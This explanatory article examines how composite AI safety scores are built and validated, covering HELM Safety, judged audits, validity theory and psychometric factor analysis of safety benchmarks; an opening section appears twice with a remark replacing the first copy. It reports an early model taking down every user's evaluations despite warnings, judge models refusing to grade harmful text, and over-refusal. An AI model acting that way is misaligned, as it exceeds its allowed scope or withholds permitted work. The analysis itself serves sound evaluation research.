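# Composite AI safety scores: what they measure and when a change in them means something

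## What a composite safety score is made of

A composite safety score is one number that sums up how safely an AI model behaves on several tests. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One test might count how often a model refuses to help with a crime, and another how often it gives true answers. Whoever runs the tests then combines the results, usually by averaging them. Each test in the score is called a component, and each prompt or scenario within a test is called an item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that test results drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

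### The main kinds

Most composite safety scores come from benchmark suites. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of items, and a suite is a collection of benchmarks run on every model. Stanford's HELM Safety (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages five benchmarks. The Risk Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety describes in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six.

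In a judged audit, an auditor, itself an AI model, plays the user and probes the model under test in a simulated conversation, with no fixed questions. A judge, usually another model, then grades the transcript. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method used at the AI developer Anthropic, the auditor can write the tested model's instructions, invent the results of its tool calls, and rewind the conversation to try something else. When Anthropic compared its own models with OpenAI's, it reported the judge's average score for each kind of behaviour across all the conversations.

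Expert-graded indices rate companies, while the other kinds rate models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' numbers within each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and the French developer Mistral scored 0.33, an F. Two of the 37 indicators, HELM Safety and the Risk Index, are themselves composites. Each reviewer decides how much they count, because the institute fixed no weights within a domain.

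Capability indices apply the same arithmetic to tests of skill, such as coding or reasoning.

### From test items to one number

For example, suppose a developer wants a safety score for a model called model A.

That last sentence came out garbled, so here is the whole section again from the start. It replaces the partial text above.

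## What a composite safety score is made of

A composite safety score is one number that sums up how safely an AI model behaves on several different tests. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One test might count how often a model refuses to help with a crime, and another how often it gives true answers. The evaluator then combines the results, usually by averaging them. Each test in the score is called a component, and each prompt or scenario within a test is called an item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the results drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

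### The main kinds

Many composite safety scores come from benchmark suites. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of items, and a suite is a collection of benchmarks run on every model. Stanford's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages results from five benchmarks. The Risk Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages results from six.

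In a judged audit, an AI model called the auditor plays the user and probes the model under test in a simulated conversation, with no fixed list of questions. A judge, usually another model, then grades the transcript. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method at the AI developer Anthropic, the auditor can write the tested model's instructions, simulate the results of its tool calls, and rewind the conversation to try something else. When Anthropic compared its own models with OpenAI's, it plotted the judge's average score over all the conversations for each kind of behaviour.

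Unlike the other kinds, expert-graded indices rate companies rather than models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers gave companies a letter grade in each of six domains, using evidence for 37 indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and the French developer Mistral scored 0.33, an F. The 37 indicators include HELM Safety and the Risk Index, which are themselves composites. Each reviewer decides how much they count, because the institute set no weights within a domain.

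Capability indices apply the same arithmetic to tests of skill, such as coding or reasoning.

### From test items to one number

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a safety score for model A and first chooses four components: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, being truthful, and resisting prompt injection. Resisting prompt injection means ignoring instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

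The choice of tests largely determines what "safety" means in the final score, and evaluators choose very differently. HELM Safety and the Risk Index, for example, have no test in common. HELM Safety includes a test of social bias, while the Risk Index includes tests of overconfidence on exam questions and wanton harm in text adventure games. A model can therefore rank differently on the two even if neither evaluator made a mistake. In the tables that the Future of Life Institute compiled in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview had the best HELM Safety average of eight models and came fifth of eight on the Risk Index.

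Components with the same name can also differ. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM Safety puts these requests to the model directly, whereas the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them and uses a different judge. The number of items also varies. HELM Safety used 321 HarmBench items at its launch, and the later version that Stanford AIMS catalogues has 400. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 after dropping items without a usable answer and items on which every model got the same mark.

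Next the developer runs the items. In the invented example, each component has 400 except prompt injection, which has 100. Some real components are of similar size. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and its *XSTest* page lists 450 prompts, which pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe.

A judge then grades each reply. The crudest judge is a string match, a program that searches the reply for set phrases. Multiple-choice items need only an answer key. For open-ended replies, evaluators mostly use another language model. When Kaiyom and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on one weak model's HarmBench replies, it successfully graded only 72.8% of them, mostly because it refused to process the harmful text. They used two other models instead and averaged their scores. Some replies are also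 hard for any judge to classify. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, attacked twelve models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and found that 31.1% of the smallest model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear compliance.

The verdict is usually a 1 or a 0, and the component score is the share of items with a 1. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or only on such proportions. This format is convenient but doesn't record severity, so a working recipe for a poison and a mildly insulting joke can lower a model's score by the same amount.

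Before averaging, the developer has to score every component so that higher means safer. The same behaviour can need opposite scores depending on the request. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, gave a refusal a 1 when the request was harmful and a 0 when it was harmless. Other components, such as attack success rate, are higher when the model is less safe, so the whole scale has to be reversed. If model A follows hidden instructions in 19 of 100 attempts, its attack success rate is 19% and its score for resisting prompt injection is 81.

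Orienting every scale so that lower means safer works just as well, and the Center for AI Safety does this in its Risk Index. Mistral's model scores 100 on one component of that index, "Virology Capabilities Test – Refusal". This is the worst possible result, because the index averages the figure without inverting it, and a lower average is better. The label can mislead readers into thinking the score is perfect, especially since the Future of Life Institute describes the component as the rate at which models refuse hazardous virology questions.

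Rescaling puts the components on a common range, here 0 to 100. Percentages are already on that range. A common way to rescale anything else is to subtract the lowest possible value, divide by the difference between the highest and lowest possible values, and multiply by 100. For example, a judge's score of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 66.7.

What remains is to weight the components and add them up:

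$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k x_k$$

Here *S* is the composite score, *K* the number of components, *x_k* the score on component *k*, and *w_k* its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Equal weights, *w_k* = 1/*K*, make the composite a plain average. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a paper on a content safety model, uses equal weights by default and presents its composites as summary indicators for comparing models. Model A scores 92, 85, 70 and 81 on the four components, so with weights of one quarter its composite is 82.0.

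When components are weighted equally, each item in a small component counts for more than each item in a large one. One more success among the 100 injection items raises the composite by a quarter of a point, while one more in a component with 400 items raises it by a sixteenth. Pal avoided this by using 80 prompts in each of five harm categories, so the average of the category rates equals the overall rate.

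A composite score sometimes leaves out one of its components. In the Future of Life Institute's table for HELM Safety, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview has 0.00 on the bias test and an average of 0.87. That average covers only the other four components, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. The zero looks like a failed run, because *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gave an earlier Gemini model 0.96 on the same test. Leaving it out may well have been right, but readers can't tell from the 0.87 alone that a component is missing. Qwen's Risk Index score likewise uses five components instead of six. The missing one is a test of resistance to attack, on which three competitors scored about 90, near the bad end of the scale. A similar score would have moved Qwen from fifth place to seventh.

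### Reliability and validity

A score can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same answer when repeated, and validity is the degree to which it measures the right thing. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but still wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is unreliable, so a single reading from it is of little use.

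Random error in a model's safety score has several sources. The wording of a prompt can change the reply, and so can the randomness with which most models generate text. Judges disagree with one another. The test items are only a sample of those that could have been written, and another sample would rank the models somewhat differently. Using more items or repeating runs averages out some of this random error but does not correct systematic error. For example, a string-match judge that counts every reply containing "I cannot" as a refusal will always misclassify replies that say "I cannot" in an opening apology and then give the harmful instructions.

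Validity is harder to check for safety than for many other things because safety is a construct, which *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) defines as an abstract concept that can be measured only through proxies. Accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook can be measured directly by counting the right answers. For safety, someone has to argue that proxies such as refusals and true answers represent it. Yu and colleagues complain that the usual language of benchmarking equates resistance to a particular set of prompts with safety in general. Kaiyom and colleagues write that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe because it doesn't cover every risk.

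### Two invented models, one point apart

Now suppose the developer trains a successor, model B, and runs the same four components on it. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Component | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 400 | 92 | 97 |
| Answering harmless requests | 400 | 85 | 79 |
| Truthfulness | 400 | 70 | 71 |
| Resisting prompt injection | 100 | 81 | 85 |
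| Composite (equal weights) | 1,300 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

The developer could announce that B is its safest model yet. Gaps of this size occur between real models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed HELM Safety averages of 0.97 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. In May 2026, it retrieved averages of 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.97 for GPT-5.5, so each company's newer model scored one point lower on a scale of 100.

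Whether the announcement would be justified depends first on whether the composite measures safety at all. B refuses more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones, and it isn't obvious that one number should cover both. It also depends on whether the gain is large enough that B would still be ahead if the developer reran both models with other items or another judge. If the gain is real, it also matters whether B has become a little safer overall or has mostly become more likely to refuse.

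## What it means for a score to measure safety

Model B's composite score is one point higher than model A's. To conclude that B is safer, the developer needs an account of what makes a score a measure of safety. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because they also score traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. They still disagree about what makes a score valid, and a safety score can be valid on one account but not on another.

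### Four accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) starts from four types of validity that a committee of the American Psychological Association had listed. Predictive and concurrent validity both depend on how well a test agrees with a criterion, an independent outcome that the tester wants to predict. Content validity depends on whether the test items cover the subject. Construct validity is for attributes that have neither an agreed criterion nor an agreed list of contents, and safety is one of these.

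For such attributes, Cronbach and Meehl wanted a theory of how the construct relates to other things, so that testers could check its predictions. They called this set of predicted relations a nomological network. A network for a safety score might predict that the score rises after safety training and drops sharply for a version of the same model without safeguards. It might also predict that high-scoring models cause fewer incidents after release, and that the score barely moves when a developer only makes the model better at maths. A failed prediction means something is wrong with either the test or the theory.

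Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists rarely test their measures against such a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI evaluators are in a worse position because, according to *Measurement to Meaning*, nobody has yet set out an explicit network for AI constructs.

Samuel Messick, writing mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, combined the separate types of validity into one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies his theory to tests of text-generating programs and emphasises validating those conclusions rather than the test itself.

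Messick also considered the consequences of using a score when judging its validity. Suppose customers choose models by a safety score that does not test how models respond to harmless requests. Developers then have a reason to train models that refuse too much, and someone who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous gets no answer. Messick would count this harm against the score's validity because it comes from something the test leaves out, but he would not count every bad result of using the score against it.

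Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought that psychologists had made validity far too complicated. As Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) summarise the view set out in *The Concept of Validity* in their own paper, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. The social effects of using a test may matter a great deal, but on this view they do not affect its validity.

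This is a hard standard for a safety score to meet. When model B outscores model A, safety would have to be an attribute that B has more of and that causes its better marks. Stewart and colleagues, who audited HELM Safety, think the question is tractable only for a single component of the score. Their candidate attribute is a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers instil this tendency through an identifiable training process, so it could at least exist and cause the model's responses.

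Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asked for an argument. The tester states what the score is supposed to mean and what people will use it for, spells out every step from the raw marks to that conclusion, and then finds evidence for the doubtful steps. For "we should replace A with B", the steps might run like this:

1. The judge graded the replies correctly.
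2. B would do about as well on other items of the same kind.
3. Doing well on test items carries over to real users.
4. The gain is worth the cost of switching.

A more modest claim, such as "B refused 388 of these 400 harmful requests", needs only the first step. On Kane's account, the same score can therefore be valid for the modest claim but invalid for the ambitious one. Borsboom and his colleagues would object that validity should be a property of the test rather than of what people say about it.

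### Effects of one attribute or parts of a definition

These accounts come apart most clearly over averages, because the same average can stand in two different relations to its components.

In a reflective measure, the components are all effects of one underlying attribute. For each component *k*,

$$x_k = \lambda_k \eta + \varepsilon_k$$

where *x_k* is the component's score, *η* the attribute, *λ_k* how strongly the component responds to the attribute, and *ε_k* everything else that affects the component, including error. Psychologists usually treat intelligence tests this way: they suppose that some general ability helps a person with both the vocabulary questions and the number puzzles. Averaging is useful because the errors partly cancel while the common cause remains.

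In a formative index, the composite score is a weighted sum of components, and that sum defines what the score's name refers to. A standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers often build from income, education and occupation. When someone loses a well-paid job, the fall in income lowers their status, rather than the reverse.

An average can measure a single attribute that drives all its components or a construct that the components make up, and the arithmetic doesn't show which. In the first case, models that do well on one component should tend to do well on the others, and dropping a component makes the score less precise without changing what it measures. Bollen and Lennox (1991), in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement*, pointed out that neither rule applies in the second case. The components may be unrelated or even negatively correlated, and leaving one out removes part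 of what the score measures.

Models A and B fit the formative reading better. B gained five points on refusing harmful requests and lost six on answering harmless ones, which is hard to explain if both scores are effects of one attribute called safety, but not if the developer defines safety as doing well on both. The Future of Life Institute listed a HELM Safety average for Gemini that left out the bias test. If the average is reflective, the omission would only make it a slightly noisier measure of the same attribute, but if it is formative, the same name now refers to a score for something different.

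Researchers have long disputed whether a formative index measures anything. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, argued that the idea confuses what measures are, and that researchers studying several distinct dimensions should measure each one separately. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, replied that some components do cause a further attribute. For example, job loss and bereavement cause stress, which can also have other causes and show up in other ways. They distinguished this case from a plain composite, a weighted sum determined entirely by its components.

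A safety average is a plain composite in this sense. Given the four component scores, there is no further fact that could make the number 83.0 right or wrong. The defence of formative measurement therefore gives it little support, unless someone can say what further attribute the components cause and how to detect it independently.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "measure". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) places approaches on a spectrum from representational to pragmatic measurement. At the representational end, numbers express relations that already hold between objects, as with length. Towards the pragmatic end, the people who design a measure partly decide what it measures, with some purpose in mind. People who call a safety average a measurement are usually best understood as using the word in the pragmatic sense, though headlines rarely make that clear.

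### Does a safety average measure nothing?

Critics of composite scores can press the point further, in an argument with two premises:

1. A score measures something only if a single attribute causes it to vary.
2. Safety is several attributes.
3. So an average of safety tests measures nothing.

The first premise is stricter than the requirement set by Borsboom and his colleagues, that the attribute exist and cause variation in the scores, which allows for other causes. Stewart and colleagues add the word "alone" with good reason, since if several things affect a score, a higher score may come from any of them. But someone who follows Kane can reject the premise, because an argument from a score to a decision needn't depend on a single attribute.

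The second premise is plausible, since social bias and overconfidence on exam questions seem to have little in common. But whether the components share a single dimension has to be tested statistically. People's scores on vocabulary tests and number puzzles are correlated, even though the tasks look different. Scores on the safety components could be correlated too, because a developer who takes safety training seriously might well improve all of them at once.

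Whether a score measures safety also depends on what "safety" means, which evaluators often leave undefined. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) separate four levels: the background concept, which covers the loose meanings people attach to a term; the systematized concept, which is an explicit definition; the instrument, such as a benchmark; and the resulting measurements. In their view, machine learning researchers tend to go from the background concept to the instrument without systematizing the concept. For safety, this means choosing tests and averaging their results without writing down the definition needed to judge whether the tests were the right ones.

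Even if both premises hold, a score with several causes measures a blend of them, so "nothing" is too strong. Stewart and colleagues accept that such a score can rank overall safety and that this is sometimes enough, but they deny that it can show which model is safer on any particular attribute. Nobody could tell from scores of 83.0 and 82.0 that B is better at resisting prompt injection and worse at answering harmless questions.

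Defenders of composites can best reply by conceding that the average doesn't measure one attribute and presenting it as a summary for a decision. Government statisticians do something similar with consumer prices. No single attribute makes rent, bread and petrol go up together, but statisticians average them to answer a definite question, roughly how much more a typical household's shopping costs than it did before. They use that question to decide what to include and how much each item should count.

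A safety composite needs the same two justifications, and small changes to the example of models A and B show how much the comparison depends on them. The first is coverage, meaning whether the components include everything that matters to the decision. If the developer had left out prompt injection, both models would score 82.3 and it would have no gain to announce. If it had left out harmless requests, B would lead by 3.3 points instead of one.

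The weights matter just as much. With equal weights, a point for refusing harmful requests counts the same as a point for answering harmless ones, though nothing about the two tests makes those points equally valuable. If harmless requests counted for 40% and the other components for 20% each, A would win by 82.6 to 82.2. A takes the lead when the weight on harmless requests reaches about 36%. A company that wants a homework helper might reasonably prefer the 40% weighting, while one worried about help with biological weapons would want very different weights, perhaps based on the severity of the harm.

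So the reply works, but it ties the score to a particular decision. A composite built for choosing a homework helper isn't necessarily a good guide for a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release. A developer who publishes an unexplained average has still chosen weights, because weighting every component equally is a choice.

### How benchmark builders justify their scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often developers of language model benchmarks supply this kind of justification. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the 522, kept 445, and recorded what each claimed to measure, how it did so and what evidence it offered.

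Of the benchmarks, 61.2% targeted a composite phenomenon, meaning one that the benchmark's article described as made up of several sub-abilities. Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues report in the main text that 47.8% of these definitions were contested, but their appendix counts 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, a slight majority contested. The data therefore support only the claim that about half were contested. They single out alignment benchmarks as often having contested targets, such as "harmlessness".

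Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other 84% can't tell from the reported analysis whether a one-point gap between two models is due to chance.

More encouragingly, when a phenomenon had parts, benchmarks usually measured them separately. The appendix lists 261 benchmarks that did and 46 that did not, so the information that a single average hides often exists. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part on its own, but they accept that combining several measures of the same concept can help when no single one is adequate. That exception covers the reflective case and does not justify averaging measures of different things.

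These shares are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covered language benchmarks of all kinds, 8.1% of which concerned alignment, and excluded benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Many of the safety evaluations that developers quote at a model's launch are published that way, so the review doesn't show whether they are better or worse than the ones it covered.

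### Matching the claim to the evidence

A benchmark with a weak claim to measure safety may still be good evidence for something. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole method on this point. It criticizes the common practice of treating a test as worthless because it does not fully measure the broad concept in its name, even when it could support a narrower claim well.

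Their method begins with what the claim is about. This may be a construct or a criterion, which in their usage is anything that someone can measure directly. The next question is whether the test measured that same thing or something else. If it measured something else, the evaluator has to say whether the result bears on the claim directly or only by way of some further construct. The wider the gap between test and claim, the more evidence the claim needs. Applied to model B, the method gives something like this:

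| Claim about model B | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| B does better than A on requests like those in the test | The items cover that kind of request, and the result holds up outside the test setting |
| B will produce fewer harmful replies in a hospital's chat service | Test scores predict the rate of harmful replies in such services |
| B is safer than A | The components fit together as a theory of safety expects, agree with other measures of safety, and don't merely reflect something else |

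An ordinary benchmark can support the first claim. The second needs records from real use, but not a theory of safety. *Measurement to Meaning* draws here on Lissitz and Samuelsen (2007), critics of Messick who held that a test can be valid for predicting an outcome even when nobody agrees on what it measures. A test that predicts outcomes would be enough for a hospital. Developers most like to make the third claim, which is by far the hardest to support.

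Running both models through the same 1,300 items doesn't ensure that their scores are comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. If only B had seen the test questions in training, the items would measure memory in B and behaviour in A.

Whether a score measures safety also matters for regulation. *Measurement to Meaning* notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have considerably more obligations. A score that fails to capture the risk would put those obligations on the wrong companies.

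### A tendency to misbehave and the harm to expect

A model can score better on alignment than earlier models and still pose more risk, although many people take a better-aligned model to be a less dangerous one. Alignment usually refers to how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of partners. In the system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a model, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. Anthropic also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

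Anthropic compared Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, so it can do more damage when it does act badly. It also tends to solve problems in ways that users find harder to follow. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more access and watch it less.

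In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation running on a server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it took down every user's similar evaluations. A model without access to other users' evaluations could have been just as reckless and done no harm.

The two claims stop looking contradictory once they are written as a product:

$$H = N \times p \times d$$

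Expected harm is *H* = *N* × *p* × *d*, where *N* is the number of occasions on which the model could misbehave, *p* is the probability that it does so on any one of them, and *d* is the average damage when it does. Alignment tests mostly estimate something like *p*. In one test of destructive actions, the rate was 0.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card. If that tenfold drop carried over to real use, expected harm would still rise if *N* × *d* grew by more than a factor of about ten.

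It is hard to tell whether it has grown that much, because Anthropic's case is qualitative and a rate from scenarios that researchers designed to tempt the model is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's risk estimates can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's scores. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

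Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit. Customers use the model together with classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, it either blocks the conversation or passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic ran its audit on this full system in about 1,000 simulated investigations and found that it scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several dimensions, including "disallowed cyberoffense", which measures how readily the system helps with clearly malicious hacking.

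This happens because Opus 4.8 is slightly more willing to help with bad requests, and the fallback sends it those requests. Anthropic still judged the full system to be safer and harder to exploit than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 can't give an attacker as much help. In the formula, *p* rose slightly and *d* fell, in Anthropic's opinion by more. The company reported no measurement of *d*, and it has an interest in its safeguards looking good. A direct test would compare how far attackers get with the full system and with Opus 5 alone.

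Anthropic's explanation also raises a problem of validity. Anthropic defines the dimension "chemical weapons uplift" as meaningful help towards acquiring, making or using chemical weapons, which sounds like a measure of how useful the help is. Yet it concedes that when scores are this low, such dimensions mostly reflect the model's willingness to help rather than the severity of the uplift. Elsewhere in the card, it recommends using the audit's scores mainly to compare models, since the absolute values are hard to interpret, but here the comparison is misleading. Willingness is a fair guide to which of two equally capable models is more dangerous, but a poor one when the less willing model is much more capable.

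On Borsboom's account, willingness to misbehave might be measurable, because it belongs to the model and could cause its responses. Expected harm also depends on who uses the model, what access they give it and who is watching, so test prompts can't measure it without further assumptions about all three. A composite of the dimensions that got worse would have fallen when Anthropic switched the fallback on, and a developer who relied on that score alone would have switched the fallback off again.

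## Whether safety tests share a single dimension

Researchers can test whether safety is one attribute or several by giving many models the same items and seeing which results rise and fall together. Two teams did this in 2026 with methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities and traits. Both concluded that one dimension isn't enough to describe safety. Some safety averages can still be meaningful, because some of the tests measure almost the same thing.

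### Separating ability from difficulty

A percentage score treats every item alike, so a model gets the same credit for refusing a blunt request as for refusing a cleverly disguised one. Item response theory, which examiners use for tests such as the GRE, estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test-taker together. Both teams relied mainly on a version with two parameters per item:

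$$P(\text{pass}) = \text{logistic}\big(a(\theta - b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. On a safety test, "ability" only means a tendency to give the response that counts as a pass, so on a refusal test it is closer to strictness than to skill. Difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point as ability increases.

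Suppose model A has an ability of 0, model B has an ability of 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A passes with a probability of 27% and B with 73%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the probabilities would be 44% and 56%, and a single reply would be much weaker evidence of which model has the higher ability. If the difficulty were −3 and the discrimination 2, both models would pass more than 99% of the time, and the item would hardly help to tell them apart.

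Software estimates these values by searching for the ones that make the observed table of passes and fails most probable. Researchers then check how well a single ability per model reproduces the table. Suppose some models refuse direct requests for bomb instructions but comply when a long story surrounds the request. A single ability could still explain this, because the disguised requests may be harder. But if other models refuse the disguised requests and comply with the direct ones, no single ranking of models and items can fit both groups. Researchers can then give each model several abilities, and each item a separate discrimination for each ability, and see whether the fit improves.

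### Factor analysis and differential item functioning

Factor analysis usually starts from the correlations between whole tests and looks for a small number of underlying factors that would produce them. For test *k* and *m* factors,

$$x_k = \lambda_{k1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{km} f_m + \varepsilon_k$$

This is the equation for a reflective measure, with several attributes instead of one. Each *f* is a factor, and each *λ*, called a loading, is how strongly the test responds to that factor. With one factor and standardized scores, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7 would therefore correlate at 0.72, −0.63 and −0.56. A single factor can produce negative correlations like these, but it can't produce two pairs of tests where the tests in each pair are strongly correlated with each other and unrelated to those in the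 other pair.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two signs that a group of tests measures one attribute. The tests should correlate with one another, and less with tests of anything else. In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers let every test load on every factor, while in a confirmatory one they decide beforehand which test belongs to which factor.

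Differential item functioning occurs when equally able members of different groups pass an item at different rates. A maths question about cricket scores may favour pupils who follow cricket over others who are just as good at maths, because it also tests knowledge of cricket. AI models can be grouped by developer. If a refusal item depends only on a model's tendency to refuse, models with the same tendency should pass it at the same rate, whichever company built them.

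### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published what they believe is the largest psychometric analysis of safety tests so far. They tested up to 192 models on 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. The structural analysis covers the 134 models that had a valid score on every item they kept. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with the two-parameter formula, then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities.

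One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Adding factors always raises this share, so the team also used standard checks on whether each one was worth adding. On a common index of fit, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97, against a conventional minimum of 0.95. The team chose three factors and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

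| Benchmark | What it tests | What graded the replies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
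| TruthfulQA | Giving true answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Judging harm in context | String match | Contextual harm |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so an average that includes both counts much the same behaviour twice. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), which means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

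Model B refuses more of both kinds of request than model A, as expected if both refusal rates depend on strictness. Two components can therefore share a dimension and still be a poor basis for an average, because a stricter model's loss on one component offsets its gain on the other.

The truthfulness factor is nearly independent of refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, while contextual harm correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. Individual tests can still be correlated even when the factors are not. Abilities on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, so models that do well on one tend to do worse on the other.

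### Averages of tests that disagree

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured how strongly the benchmarks within various composites correlate. The three pairwise correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard averaged −0.18. When the team reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that a model earned the point for refusing a harmless request, the average rose to 0.78.

They then used only 25 items per model to predict how models would rank on each composite. For the refusal composite, the predicted ranking correlated with the real one at 0.79 before the reversal and at 0.96 after it. Across the seven composites they tried, predictions from 25 items were more accurate when the composite's members agreed more closely.

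The reversal, which the team describes as correcting the composite, makes the average a better measure of refusal strictness, but a model that refused everything would now get full marks. Someone who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones has good reason to keep the original scoring. With that scoring, the composite is a formative index, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that any combined score involves a choice about how to value these outcomes.

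### Shorter tests and their limits

Once researchers know each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can drop the items that reveal little. The information an item gives about a model's ability is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

where *P* is the model's chance of passing. With a discrimination of 2, an item that the model has an even chance of passing gives 1 unit of information. The very easy item in the earlier example gives about 0.01 for model A, so it takes around a hundred items like that to match one well-chosen item.

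Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor, using less than 2% of all the items. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. The rankings from the short tests correlated with the full rankings at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. With random sets of 25 items, the correlations were 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped a lot with truthfulness and only slightly with the other two.

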